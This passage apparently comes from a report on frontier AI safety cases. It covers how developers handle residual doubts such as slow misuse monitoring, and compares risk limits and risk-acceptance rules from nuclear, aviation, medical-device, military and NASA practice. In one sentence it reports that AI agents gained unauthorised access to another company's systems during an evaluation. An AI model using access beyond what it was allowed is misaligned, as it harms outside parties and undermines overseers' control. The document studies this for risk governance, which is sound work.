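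They do allow a developer to treat a poorly supported claim as an assumption, but only if the developer can reliably enforce the claim, can reliably notice when it fails and respond, or can reasonably require somebody else to control the matter. Their example is software that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. Its developers may assume that the photographs cover everything a human inspector would have examined, because they can check the coverage and take more pictures. The claim that new attacks will be detected within a day does not meet the condition so easily, because the developer would learn that monitoring had been slow only when it finally found the attack, after the extra days of harm.

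There is still a good case for writing numbers down. Suppose two reviewers both describe the risk from slow monitoring as "low", and someone asks them for figures:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that someone uses the model for a new kind of attack | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that monitoring takes more than a day to detect it | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that late detection leads to more than $1 billion of damage | 1% | 20% |
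| Yearly chance of such damage | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |

The two reviewers used the same word for estimates that differ by a factor of 100. They differ by a factor of five on the speed of monitoring and by a factor of 20 on the damage. If the second reviewer adopted the first's figure for speed, the second estimate would fall from 20 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. Adopting the first's figure for damage instead would lower it to 1 in 1,000. The developer would therefore learn more by studying how quickly damage builds up than by arguing about the monitoring team, even though the original doubt was about monitoring.

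An error in the estimate of how often attacks happen would not change that conclusion, as with the number of gangs in the ransomware model. Barrett and colleagues similarly found in their own attempt that credible figures were very hard to get, but thought that looking for them could improve a safety case. However, the figures cover only what the reviewers thought of, and an attack that killed people without costing much money would not appear in the table. Numbers used this way can help in planning the next month's work, but they are a poor basis for accepting the risk.

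### Assuming the worst or allowing less

If no estimate is good enough, the developer can try to base the decision on something else. The alternatives remove the doubt, limit the harm it could lead to, or move the doubt to another claim, which is worthwhile if the new claim is easier to check.

One option is to assume the worst. A developer could assume that every new kind of attack goes unnoticed for months, instead of estimating how slow monitoring is. This works well for probabilities, which cannot be higher than one, but damage has no such limit. The developer would still have to say how many attacks there might be and the most damage any of them could do, and it cannot foresee either. Assuming the worst therefore limits the risk from the doubt only if something else already limits the harm.

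Less extreme bounds depend on how confident the assessor is that the safety argument is right. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) assume that any argument for very high safety might be wrong, and suggest studying history to learn roughly how much to doubt such arguments for each kind of system. Frontier AI has too short a history for this to help much. Safe operation can later lower the bound, as in the earlier example, but a year with no detected attacks is weak evidence that monitoring works, because there may have been no attack to detect, or monitoring may not yet have found one that happened.

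Another option is to make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the chance of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is at most a stated percentage. The weaker claim is generally easier to believe, but supporting it for new kinds of attack requires the numbers that are missing.

A developer can avoid putting a number on a doubt by claiming only what its tests showed. Such claims were better supported in the scheming case. But a deployed model will face situations the tests didn't cover. If the developer narrows the claim and releases the model as before, the doubt remains, and the person who approves the release has to deal with it without help from the safety case.

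Narrowing the permitted use is better, because it changes what can happen. Suppose the developer lets only a few vetted security firms use the model for cyber work and blocks it for everyone else. If the block holds, slow monitoring of everyone else no longer matters much. The developer has replaced a doubt about unforeseen attacks with doubts about stolen accounts, dishonest customers and ways around the block. These may be serious, but they are familiar security problems, and the developer can hire people to try to break in. A restriction on use also comes much closer than one-day detection to meeting Hafver and colleagues' condition for an assumption, since the developer can enforce and check it.

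The developer could also choose uses in which mistakes do little damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that training an AI agent through a debate game makes it mostly honest. Since "mostly" allows for errors, the sketch includes a separate claim that the deployment context can tolerate some of them, which someone then has to show. A hundred small errors scattered through a year of research summaries may do no harm, but the same number in the analysis of one safety test could. The sketch also depends on solving several open research problems, so for now it is closer to a plan than a usable argument.

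Restricting use makes a general-purpose model less valuable, because its value comes largely from uses the developer did not plan. When the developer rules out a use to avoid a doubt, honest customers lose it too.

### Safeguards and recovery

A developer can leave the doubt about monitoring unresolved and add protection that would work even if monitoring were slow. Bishop and colleagues similarly recommend "backup" arguments that still support safety if the main argument turns out to be wrong.

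The most useful safeguards here don't depend on recognising the attack. If the developer limits how much work the model will do for any one account, the limit applies to both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. A second monitoring team would probably add less. Both teams would look for signs they had learned from past attacks, so a new attack might get past both, and a calculation that treated the teams as independent would be far too optimistic.

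Safeguards limit the harm if the doubt proves justified, provided that they don't fail for the same reason as monitoring. Engineers can look for shared software, data and staff, but they can't check whether the designers of both overlooked the same kind of attack. Even a limit on use assumes that an attack needs many requests, and it does little against one that needs only a few.

Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, by arguing that society or the affected organisations could withstand the harm and recover. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report from Singapore's AI safety institute, has a chapter on societal resilience that covers monitoring of AI across society, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

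Resilience has an advantage when nobody can foresee the attack, because it can still be tested. A hospital can switch off its records system for a day to find out whether staff can keep treating patients and restore the data, regardless of what might cause a real failure. For harms of this kind, the developer can ask whether known services would continue and recover, rather than which unknown attacks might disrupt them.

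Anyone making this argument still has to show that the resilience is "sufficient", which requires part of the missing estimate. A hospital that can manage a problem for a day may not manage it for a month, or when every nearby hospital has the same problem. Resilience also can't reverse deaths. It limits harm only when the damage is repairable and stays within what people have prepared for.

It also moves much of the work to others. The hospital has to pay for the exercise, and it may never have heard of the developer's safety case. In Long's terms, the developer either includes organisations it does not control within the system boundary or leaves its main protection outside it. Hafver and colleagues would allow an assumption about something another party controls, if it is reasonable to demand that the party control it. A developer that relies on hospitals, banks and power companies should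 at least ask them whether they are ready.

### Approval that runs out, and not deploying

A decision-maker can also approve deployment for a limited time and state in advance what would end the approval. The reviewers of the scheming case think a developer should justify how long its safety case stays valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a kind of time limit. According to the reviewers, DeepMind has an alert threshold for each critical level of a dangerous ability. If a model does not reach the threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level either. This assumption is reasonable only if abilities grow slowly enough between rounds, and DeepMind is working to improve some of those abilities.

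A time limit on approval reduces exposure. If the risk is constant over time, three months of deployment carry about a quarter of the risk of a full year. But four such approvals in a row add up to the full year's risk, so the limit helps little unless the developer learns something before each renewal.

What the developer can learn depends on the conditions it sets for withdrawing the model. "Withdraw the model if monitoring finds a new kind of attack" is a bad condition when the doubt is about monitoring, because it relies on that same monitoring. A better condition would use a practice attack. An outside team could devise attacks that the monitoring staff have not seen, and the developer would withdraw the model if the staff took more than a day to detect one. This would test how quickly the staff detect attacks that are new to them, but it could not test attacks that nobody has foreseen.

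The safest condition is that approval lapses on a fixed date unless someone makes a fresh case for it, because the model then has to come down even if nobody has noticed a problem. Someone still has to shut it down, though. Barrett and colleagues' panel gave a 67% chance that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. That figure is worth little, but the concern is plausible when customers depend on the model. Time limits are also no use once the developer has published the model's weights, because it can no longer be withdrawn. Even when a model can be withdrawn, a time limit only restricts how long it can do harm if the doubt proves justified, and a fast attack could do its damage in the first week.

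Not deploying the model removes the doubt about monitoring, because no customer can use the model for an attack. This option needs no estimate, and it is already the default if the developer bears the burden of proof. But it gives up all the model's benefits, including any help to people defending against attacks.

Keeping a model in-house because of an unresolved doubt doesn't remove every risk. Thieves might steal the weights, and the developer's staff may use the model themselves. Testing can also affect outsiders. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems run by the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. The developer therefore still needs a safety case for testing and using the model internally, and that case will also have doubts.

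## Limits on acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation and medical devices

Once a developer has estimated the risk from unresolved doubts, or limited the harm they could lead to, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. Older industries do this in several ways. British regulators set upper and lower thresholds for risk, and the law requires operators to keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Aviation authorities set a maximum rate for each kind of failure. The US nuclear regulator compares the risk from a reactor with risks people already face, and makers of medical devices weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to patients.

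### Britain's ceiling and floor

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published the first version of its "tolerability of risk" framework in 1988, in response to Sir Frank Layfield's report on the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the framework to other industries.

Risks above the ceiling are unacceptable except in unusual circumstances. Risks below the floor are "broadly acceptable", comparable to crossing the road or taking a train. Those in between are "tolerable", which the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) distinguishes from acceptable. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible.

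The table gives the main yearly limits. The nuclear figures come from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July.

| Risk | Ceiling per year | Floor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, all industries | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, all industries | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of any one person from accidents at a nuclear site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
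| Nuclear accidents at one site killing 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| One industrial accident killing 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | none given |

The nuclear count of 100 deaths includes people who die years later from radiation. For less severe accidents, ONR's ceiling on frequency falls as the dose rises. Accidents that would give someone off the site 1 to 10 millisieverts may happen at most once in ten years, and those that would give more than 1,000 at most once in 10,000 years. An average person in the UK receives about 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

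Apart from some limits on radiation doses, these numbers are guidance for inspectors and have no legal force. The legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and the duty applies to risks of any size. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* points out that an operator can do everything reasonably practicable and still be above the ceiling. An operator below the floor can also be breaking the law if it has ignored a cheap improvement, though ONR would not normally look for one.

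ONR lets an existing plant run above the ceiling only if nothing practicable would reduce the risk in the short term and there is a plan to bring the risk down. It allows this partly because some facilities, such as stores of radioactive waste, cannot be switched off. That reason would be hard to apply to an AI developer that can still withdraw its model.

### The capability example against the ceiling

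In the invented example, a 5% doubt about a model's abilities led to a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of an incident killing 100 people. HSE's ceiling for an accident killing 50 or more is 1 in 5,000, or 2 in 10,000. The risk from this one doubt is two and a half times the ceiling, so the developer would have to reduce it before release.

Suppose the developer starts checking the identity of users who want help with this kind of work, and the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. That is half of HSE's ceiling, but the answer depends a great deal on which ceiling the developer uses:

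| Test | Ceiling per year | Before the checks | After the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 50 or more deaths | 2 in 10,000 | 2.5 times the ceiling | half the ceiling |
| HSE's figure adjusted for 100 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 5 times the ceiling | at the ceiling |
| ONR, 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 50 times the ceiling | 10 times the ceiling |

The second row follows the common engineering practice of extending HSE's single figure into a line on which the permitted frequency halves each time the number of deaths doubles. The third row shows that a risk the chemical industry might tolerate can be unacceptable at a nuclear site.

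The limits on individual risk would not help here. If the expected 0.05 deaths a year fell evenly on a population of 70 million, each person's yearly risk would be about 7 in 10 billion, some 1,400 times below the floor. A limit on individual risk protects people living beside a chemical works because they bear much more of its risk than anyone else. But an attack with an AI model's help could happen anywhere, and when a risk of many deaths is spread across a whole country, each person's share can look negligible.

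In Britain, though, limits on societal risk, the risk of many deaths at once, are weaker than limits on individual risk. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the societal limits as guidance that industries apply very differently. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical plants and other major hazards, says HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE instead asks companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily. If regulators copied that policy for AI, they could not force companies to reduce the risk in the example.

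A limit also applies to the total risk, so two independent doubts that each contribute 1 in 10,000 would together reach HSE's limit of 2 in 10,000.

The developer also could not pass by approving the model for a few months at a time. ONR tells inspectors not to accept short duration as the only argument for a higher risk, or any justification that relies on averaging the risk over a longer period. It also warns them about operators who keep extending a supposedly temporary arrangement.

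ONR wants best estimates for these comparisons because the limits were drawn from real industrial experience. A cautious bound can therefore fail a test that a fair estimate would pass. If the developer had to assume that an incident was certain, the risk in the example would be 250 times HSE's ceiling. A doubt would then pass only if it had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being true, and few doubts about AI are that unlikely to be true. ONR accepts reasonably cautious assumptions where best estimates are impracticable. Where the hazard (the harm that could happen) is high or knowledge of the risk is poor, its inspectors may concentrate on the hazard and leave aside its probability.

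ONR would probably not make this comparison, because the example concerns a deliberate attack and ONR does not use its risk framework for security. An "intelligent adversary" plans around defences in ways that numerical estimates do not capture well, so ONR looks at the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and what a successful attack would do. This seems a sensible warning for AI developers, since many of the risks they worry about most come from misuse. The ceiling is still useful as a rough check. A doubt that is fifty times the ceiling, on the developer's own figures, needs more than a written justification.

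### The cost test

Between the ceiling and the floor, the operator has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ONR reduces it to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't the operator do it? Operators answer mainly with reasoned argument, but may support it with a cost-benefit calculation.

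To do that, the operator needs a money value for preventing a death and a "disproportion factor", which is how many times greater than its benefit a measure's cost must be before the operator can refuse it. No court has fixed the factor. At the public inquiry into Sizewell B, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and about ten for high ones. ONR still starts from that evidence. ONR's guide refers to official values for preventing a death but doesn't give one. The calculation below uses £2 million, a round figure close to what the Department for Transport has used for road deaths in recent years. The results are proportional to this value.

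The identity checks cut the yearly chance of an incident by 4 in 10,000. With 100 deaths per incident, they prevent 0.04 deaths a year on average, worth £80,000. Even with a factor of ten, the developer would have to spend at most £800,000 a year on them. If they cost £3 million, the developer could refuse them under the cost test alone. But the risk was above the ceiling, and ONR does not allow cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. Under its approach, the developer would have to pay for the checks, find another remedy or withhold the model.

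The test matters more for the remaining risk of 1 in 10,000. Removing it completely would prevent 0.01 deaths a year, a benefit worth £20,000. A factor of ten seems right for a risk so close to the ceiling, so the developer would have to spend up to £200,000 a year. A team of specialists reading suspicious requests might cost £500,000 a year, which is 25 times the benefit even if the team never missed an attack. The developer could therefore reasonably stop reducing the risk.

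This answer is fragile. ONR says it is usually right to count the cost of cleaning up and other social and economic harm outside the site. Suppose an incident would also do £5 billion of damage:

| | Deaths only | Deaths and other damage |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit of removing the remaining risk | £20,000 | £520,000 |
| Most the developer must spend, factor of two | £40,000 | £1.04 million |
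| Most the developer must spend, factor of ten | £200,000 | £5.2 million |

Although the model, the doubt and the attackers have not changed, the review team now costs less than the benefit it could bring, so the developer would have to hire it unless it worked badly. A measure that deals with several doubts at once should also get credit for all of them. Judging the measure against each doubt separately could lead a developer to reject it even when it is well worth its cost.

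The costs may include lost profit. ONR's example is a power station that must shut down while engineers fit new equipment, and it counts only the extra downtime that the work causes. For an AI developer, lost sales could be by far the largest cost. A restriction that lost £10 million of profit a year would fail the test even in the last row of the table. The more profitable the model, the fewer restrictions would count as reasonably practicable, which is a strange result for a safety rule. A developer could not, however, avoid a restriction by saying it was unaffordable, because ONR expects the same of large and small companies, whatever they can afford.

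ONR guards against some of this by not accepting a cost-benefit calculation as the whole argument or as a reason for rejecting "relevant good practice", meaning precautions that regulators recognise as sufficient in similar circumstances. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* adds that judgements of gross disproportion should take account of many people dying at once, which a plain sum of expected deaths does not. But good practice is only a starting point for novel risks, and frontier AI has little good practice that everyone accepts.

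### British rules in flux

Both the limits and the cost test may soon change. In 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation concluded that excessive caution was making new power stations slow and expensive to build. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the taskforce's proposal to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The idea has some judicial support, as the gross disproportion test was criticised in a 2011 case, *Quantum v Baker*, as "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law.

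If the developer could reject a safety measure whenever its cost exceeded its benefit, the most it would have to spend on the remaining risk, counting deaths alone, would fall from £200,000 to £20,000. The UK government has not gone that far. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with final proposals due by the end of 2026. It also promised an expert panel to clarify how the industry should apply the tolerability framework, but ruled out a review of the framework itself.

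The panel was due to report in June. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR (2026) plans to publish its final principles by the end of the year. It will update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings, so the nuclear figures here are provisional.

The draft already changes some of the floors. For radiation from normal operation, ONR would raise the floor for the public from 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ministers had called overly conservative, to 0.1. The draft also renames the floors from "objectives" to "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they show where inspectors should stop looking and are not targets for operators. It keeps the limits for accidents killing 100 or more people the same as in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles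 for Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation authorities limit how likely a failure may be according to its severity, rather than asking airliner manufacturers to weigh costs against lives for each hazard. Under section 25.1309 of the US rules for large aircraft, and the matching European rule, a catastrophic failure, normally one that causes the loss of the aircraft and most people in it, must be "extremely improbable". Official guidance interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and allows less serious failures to happen more often. The rules also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The US Federal Aviation Administration kept both requirements when it revised its rule in 2024.

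The European guidance explains where the billion came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways of failing catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

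(1 in 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. Still, because the method starts from a total and divides it up, it limits the combined risk, which setting a separate limit for each doubt does not. A developer could do the same with residual doubts. If it accepted a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and expected 20 doubts, it could allow 1 in 200,000 a year for each. It would need a basis for the total, though, and AI has no accident record like aviation's. If the list of doubts were incomplete, each share would also be too large.

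The limit applies to each hour of flight, so the yearly risk grows with the size of the fleet. If a type of aircraft flies ten million hours a year, a given failure with a probability exactly at the limit has about a 1% chance of happening somewhere in the fleet each year. That is 50 times HSE's ceiling for an accident killing 50 or more people. HSE's ceiling applies to a single industrial site, so the two limits don't conflict, but an AI developer would have to decide which is the better comparison. Thousands of people may be using one model at the same moment, so a limit per conversation could look very strict and still permit a high yearly risk.

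Manufacturers can justify a failure rate of one in a billion for hardware because they know roughly how often parts fail and can fit several that fail independently. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a program recurs in every copy whenever the same conditions arise, so running identical code on three computers gives little protection against it. Nor can anyone test software for long enough to observe a failure rate that low.

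For software, regulators therefore accept evidence about how engineers built and checked it. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent must verify the work for 30 of them. Software whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 26. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code and back, and test the code's logic thoroughly. The standard does not assign a failure rate to any of these levels, so an engineer who treats compliance as evidence for a particular rate is adding their own judgement.

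People trust the DO-178C process for aviation software partly because of its decades of service and partly because those who follow it come to understand the software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think such understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning. A developer could produce the same paperwork for a trained network, but the network has no line of code that corresponds to "refuse to help with this attack", so the paperwork would lack the understanding that helps make it persuasive.

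They recommend trusting the AI less and surrounding it with simpler systems that can detect and stop a dangerous action. Engineers could then apply conventional assurance methods to those guards. This approach suits a machine with clear limits, such as a vehicle that must not exceed a certain speed, better than a general-purpose model, because a guard needs a precise definition of what it must prevent. Whether a question about a virus is dangerous may depend on who is asking and what they already know, and a guard able to judge that would probably need to be an AI system too.

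### Comparison with risks people already face

In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set two numerical goals for how much a reactor may add to the risks of ordinary life. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

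At the time, about 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The goals are easy to explain to the public, but they depend on a baseline that can change for reasons unrelated to nuclear power. By 2022 the accidental death rate had risen from about 5 to nearly 7 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the goal would then have allowed reactors to be about a third more dangerous, though people's tolerance of nuclear accidents had not obviously changed.

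Calculating deaths among neighbours is laborious, so in practice the Commission uses benchmarks for earlier stages of an accident. The benchmark for serious damage to the reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. For a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could take protective action, it is 1 in 100,000. These frequencies are easier to estimate because engineers can calculate them from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies.

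The same measures govern changes to existing reactors. Under the 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the Commission's staff treat a proposed increase in the yearly chance of core damage as follows:

| Increase in yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | May approve, unless the reactor's total risk seems unusually high |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | May approve if the total stays below 1 in 10,000 |
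| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally refuse |

Besides showing that the increase in risk is small, the operator must show that the plant keeps its layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and must monitor the effects of the change. Staff also look at the combined effect of past changes, because a hundred increases of 1 in 1,000,000 would by themselves reach the 1 in 10,000 benchmark. An AI developer that compared each model only with the one before it could accumulate risk in the same way, even if each increase looked small.

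In May 2025 the president ordered the Commission to rewrite its regulations and guidance by November 2026. The rewrite may replace the figures above, which come from the 1986 statement and the 2018 guide.

For the capability example, a comparison with existing risk would need the yearly chance of the same attack without the model. If that chance were 2 in 1,000, the doubt would add 5 in 10,000, raising the risk by a quarter. If it were 2 in 100,000, the same addition would make an attack about 26 times as likely. A developer in the first case could call the added risk modest, although it is the same in both. The comparison is therefore most lenient where existing risk is already high, and it is misleading when nobody knows the baseline.

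### Benefit against overall residual risk

A risk limit that suits a power station would rule out much of medicine. Suppose complications from a heart implant kill 1 in 1,000 patients each year. That risk equals the British limit for workers and is ten times the limit for the public. If patients have a 3% yearly chance of sudden death without the implant, and it halves that chance, it prevents 15 deaths per 1,000 patients a year and causes one. Most of these patients would want it. In patients whose yearly chance of sudden death is only 1 in 1,000, the same implant would prevent half a death per 1,000 a year and cause one, so doctors should not give it to them.

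ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets no universal limit on acceptable risk. Its 2019 edition requires the manufacturer to write down its own criteria for acceptable risk, analyse each hazard, reduce the risks and compare each remaining risk with those criteria. If a remaining risk doesn't meet them and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it if evidence shows that the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. European law is stricter about reducing risk, requiring manufacturers to cut risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

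The manufacturer must then weigh the *overall* residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks taken together, against the benefits of the intended use, and tell users about significant residual risks. The British cost test has no close equivalent to this overall judgement. A device can fail it even if each of its risks passed separately. The same step would catch a safety case whose many small doubts add up to a large one, although the standard lets the manufacturer choose how to add them up.

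The standard also covers hazards whose probability nobody can estimate. The manufacturer must list their possible consequences and use the list when evaluating and controlling the risk. Guidance for manufacturers includes software failure and sabotage among its examples, and suggests judging such hazards mainly by severity. This test comes closer than the others to addressing the doubts that AI developers find hardest, such as slow detection of a new kind of attack. It helps a manufacturer decide where to add protection, but it doesn't make clear when to stop, because a hazard with severe enough consequences will always look bad when judged mainly by severity.

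### What frontier AI lacks

All these tests rest on some operating history. Aviation's record supplied both the overall limit and the failure rates of parts, and device makers can run clinical trials. Nuclear regulators have less experience to learn from because severe accidents are rare, as ONR concedes. Engineers therefore estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failures of individual parts, which are more common. An AI developer can make similar estimates for account checks or shutdown procedures, which it can rehearse and measure. It has no comparable record for the model itself. The model's behaviour may change with each new version, and attackers' behaviour changes too.

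Most of the tests also assume that the worst case has a limit. A reactor holds a known quantity of radioactive material, an aircraft carries a known number of people, and a faulty implant harms the patients who have it. British limits for multiple deaths apply to any accident that kills at least 50 or 100 people, however many more die. This works tolerably well when physics or geography limits the number of deaths. In the capability example, raising the deaths per incident from 100 to 100,000 would make no difference under ONR's limit for accidents killing 100 or more. It would make the benefit in the cost test a thousand times larger, but that test gives no usable answer if the possible loss has no bound.

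For the most serious accidents, ONR's draft asks operators to show that large or early releases of radiation are "practically eliminated", instead of relying on a ceiling. Operators must show with a high degree of confidence either that such releases are physically impossible or that the design makes them extremely unlikely. To show that they are extremely unlikely, operators need engineering arguments as well as probabilities. An AI developer could try to make a comparable case by showing that a model lacks the knowledge needed for a mass-casualty attack, but doubt about hidden abilities would undermine that case.

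The people who bear a risk do not always choose it or benefit from it. Patients usually bear the risk of their own treatment and can refuse it, and airline passengers choose to fly. People near a nuclear plant have less choice, which is one reason for limiting the risk to each of them and for comparing nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity. The victims of an attack planned with an AI model's help might never have used the model, and might live in a country where the developer doesn't sell it. They may benefit indirectly, from better medicines for example, but no one can say by how much, because even the developer does not know all the model's uses.

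These gaps are much smaller for a model restricted to one purpose. If hospitals use a model only to help read scans, the developer can identify which patients benefit, count the errors and compare them with the errors doctors make when working alone. Regulators already approve such AI systems as medical devices. If the model is general-purpose, its developer cannot use the results from hospitals to justify releasing it to everyone, because the users, the victims and the worst case would be different.

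## Who may accept a risk, and how acceptance has gone wrong

Even where an industry has a limit on risk, someone has to decide that a particular system meets it, or that the system should go ahead anyway, and take responsibility for the decision. The US military and NASA have detailed rules on who decides, who else must agree, what they must record and when they must decide again.

### The military risk matrix

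The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, requires someone with the right authority to accept every known risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version as current.

Engineers first rate the severity of the accident that a hazard could cause. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm. The engineers then rate how likely the accident is and read the risk level from a matrix:

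| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of a risk determines who may accept it. Under the department's procurement policy, the manager of a single program may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to an executive who oversees several programs, and high risks go to the head of procurement for the whole military service, such as the Army. A manager under pressure to deliver one aircraft on time therefore can't decide alone to accept a serious risk to its crew.

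A representative of the people who will use the system must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. The representative's rank must match that of the person accepting the risk, which presumably makes an objection harder to dismiss.

The matrix is useful for sending a decision to the right person, but the capability example shows that it is a poor measure of risk. The doubt in that example carried a yearly chance of 5 in 10,000 of an incident killing 100 people. In the military's sample scale, "remote" covers chances from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million over an item's life. If the developer deploys the model for one year, the risk is catastrophic and remote, which the matrix rates as "serious". Over three years the chance rises to about 15 in 10,000, which makes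 it "occasional" and the risk "high". A developer that counted one year at a time could therefore keep the decision away from its most senior executive. A one-year deployment would stay at "serious" even if the identity checks cut the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000. It would also stay there if the incident killed 100,000 people instead of 100.

As in aviation, engineers assess software separately. They rate it by the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has, instead of estimating a probability of failure. If software could cause a death or serious injury before anyone could intervene, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they leave any of this work unfinished, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager must then fund the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting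 a high risk.

This rule would suit doubts for which nobody has a credible probability estimate. Engineers could not complete the required analysis for a neural network. If an AI agent controlled dangerous equipment without supervision, its risk would therefore be rated high by default, and its developer could not lower the rating by guessing a small probability.

If accident reports, user complaints or experience with similar systems show that an accepted risk is higher than people thought, someone with the right authority must accept the revised risk. The Department of Defense also keeps the documents behind each decision for the life of the system, so that later reviewers can see what the signatory knew.

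### NASA's division of the decision

A crew risk at NASA must end in one of two ways. Under NASA's *NPD 8700.1F*, its policy on safety and mission success, managers have to close the risk or formally accept it. NASA's *NPR 8000.4C*, its rules for managing risk, divides an acceptance among three parties:

- The project manager signs and is accountable for the decision.
- A "technical authority", a specialist in engineering, safety or medicine who is independent of the project, judges whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the power to accept this risk, and whether the risk is acceptable.
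- An official spokesperson for the people in danger, such as astronauts or test pilots, consents on their behalf, as do their supervisors.

If the technical authority disagrees, the decision goes up one level of management. If the technical authority agrees, the manager still reports the acceptance one level up so that someone can track the total risk accepted. Tracking the total addresses a weakness of the military matrix, which rates each hazard separately.

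NASA also applies these rules when a project relaxes a safety requirement or cancels a test it had promised to run, even if nobody describes the decision as accepting a risk. By that standard, an AI developer that cut short its red-team exercise to meet a release date would need a signature accepting the risk. An organisation that takes delivery of a system from another must examine the risks that the supplier accepted, partly because it may be able to reduce them. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model would likewise have to examine the risks that the developer accepted, instead of relying on the developer's approval alone.

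*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how staff at NASA's Goddard centre can challenge a decision they think is wrong. Anyone, however junior, can file a formal dissent. The two sides first agree on what they disagree about, then each sets out the risks as it sees them, and a manager decides. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency, and NASA forbids retaliation. NASA expects the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. That is reasonable for most engineering disputes, but someone who objects because nobody has studied a danger may not have the data to support their argument.

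### What belongs in the record

Bloomfield and Rushby want the assessor of a safety case to finish with a "sentencing statement", a written verdict on the case. Their 2022 account of Assurance 2.0 allows three verdicts: the system is adequately safe, it is unsafe, or the case is insufficient to tell. Without the third, an assessor might choose "safe" simply because nobody had shown any danger.

The assessor must also explain why the verdict deserves trust. Under the suggested headings, they confirm that they understand the system and what is at stake, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, have looked for doubts, know what evidence would disprove the case, and have dealt with their own biases. An assessor who only read and signed the file would struggle to confirm the last three.

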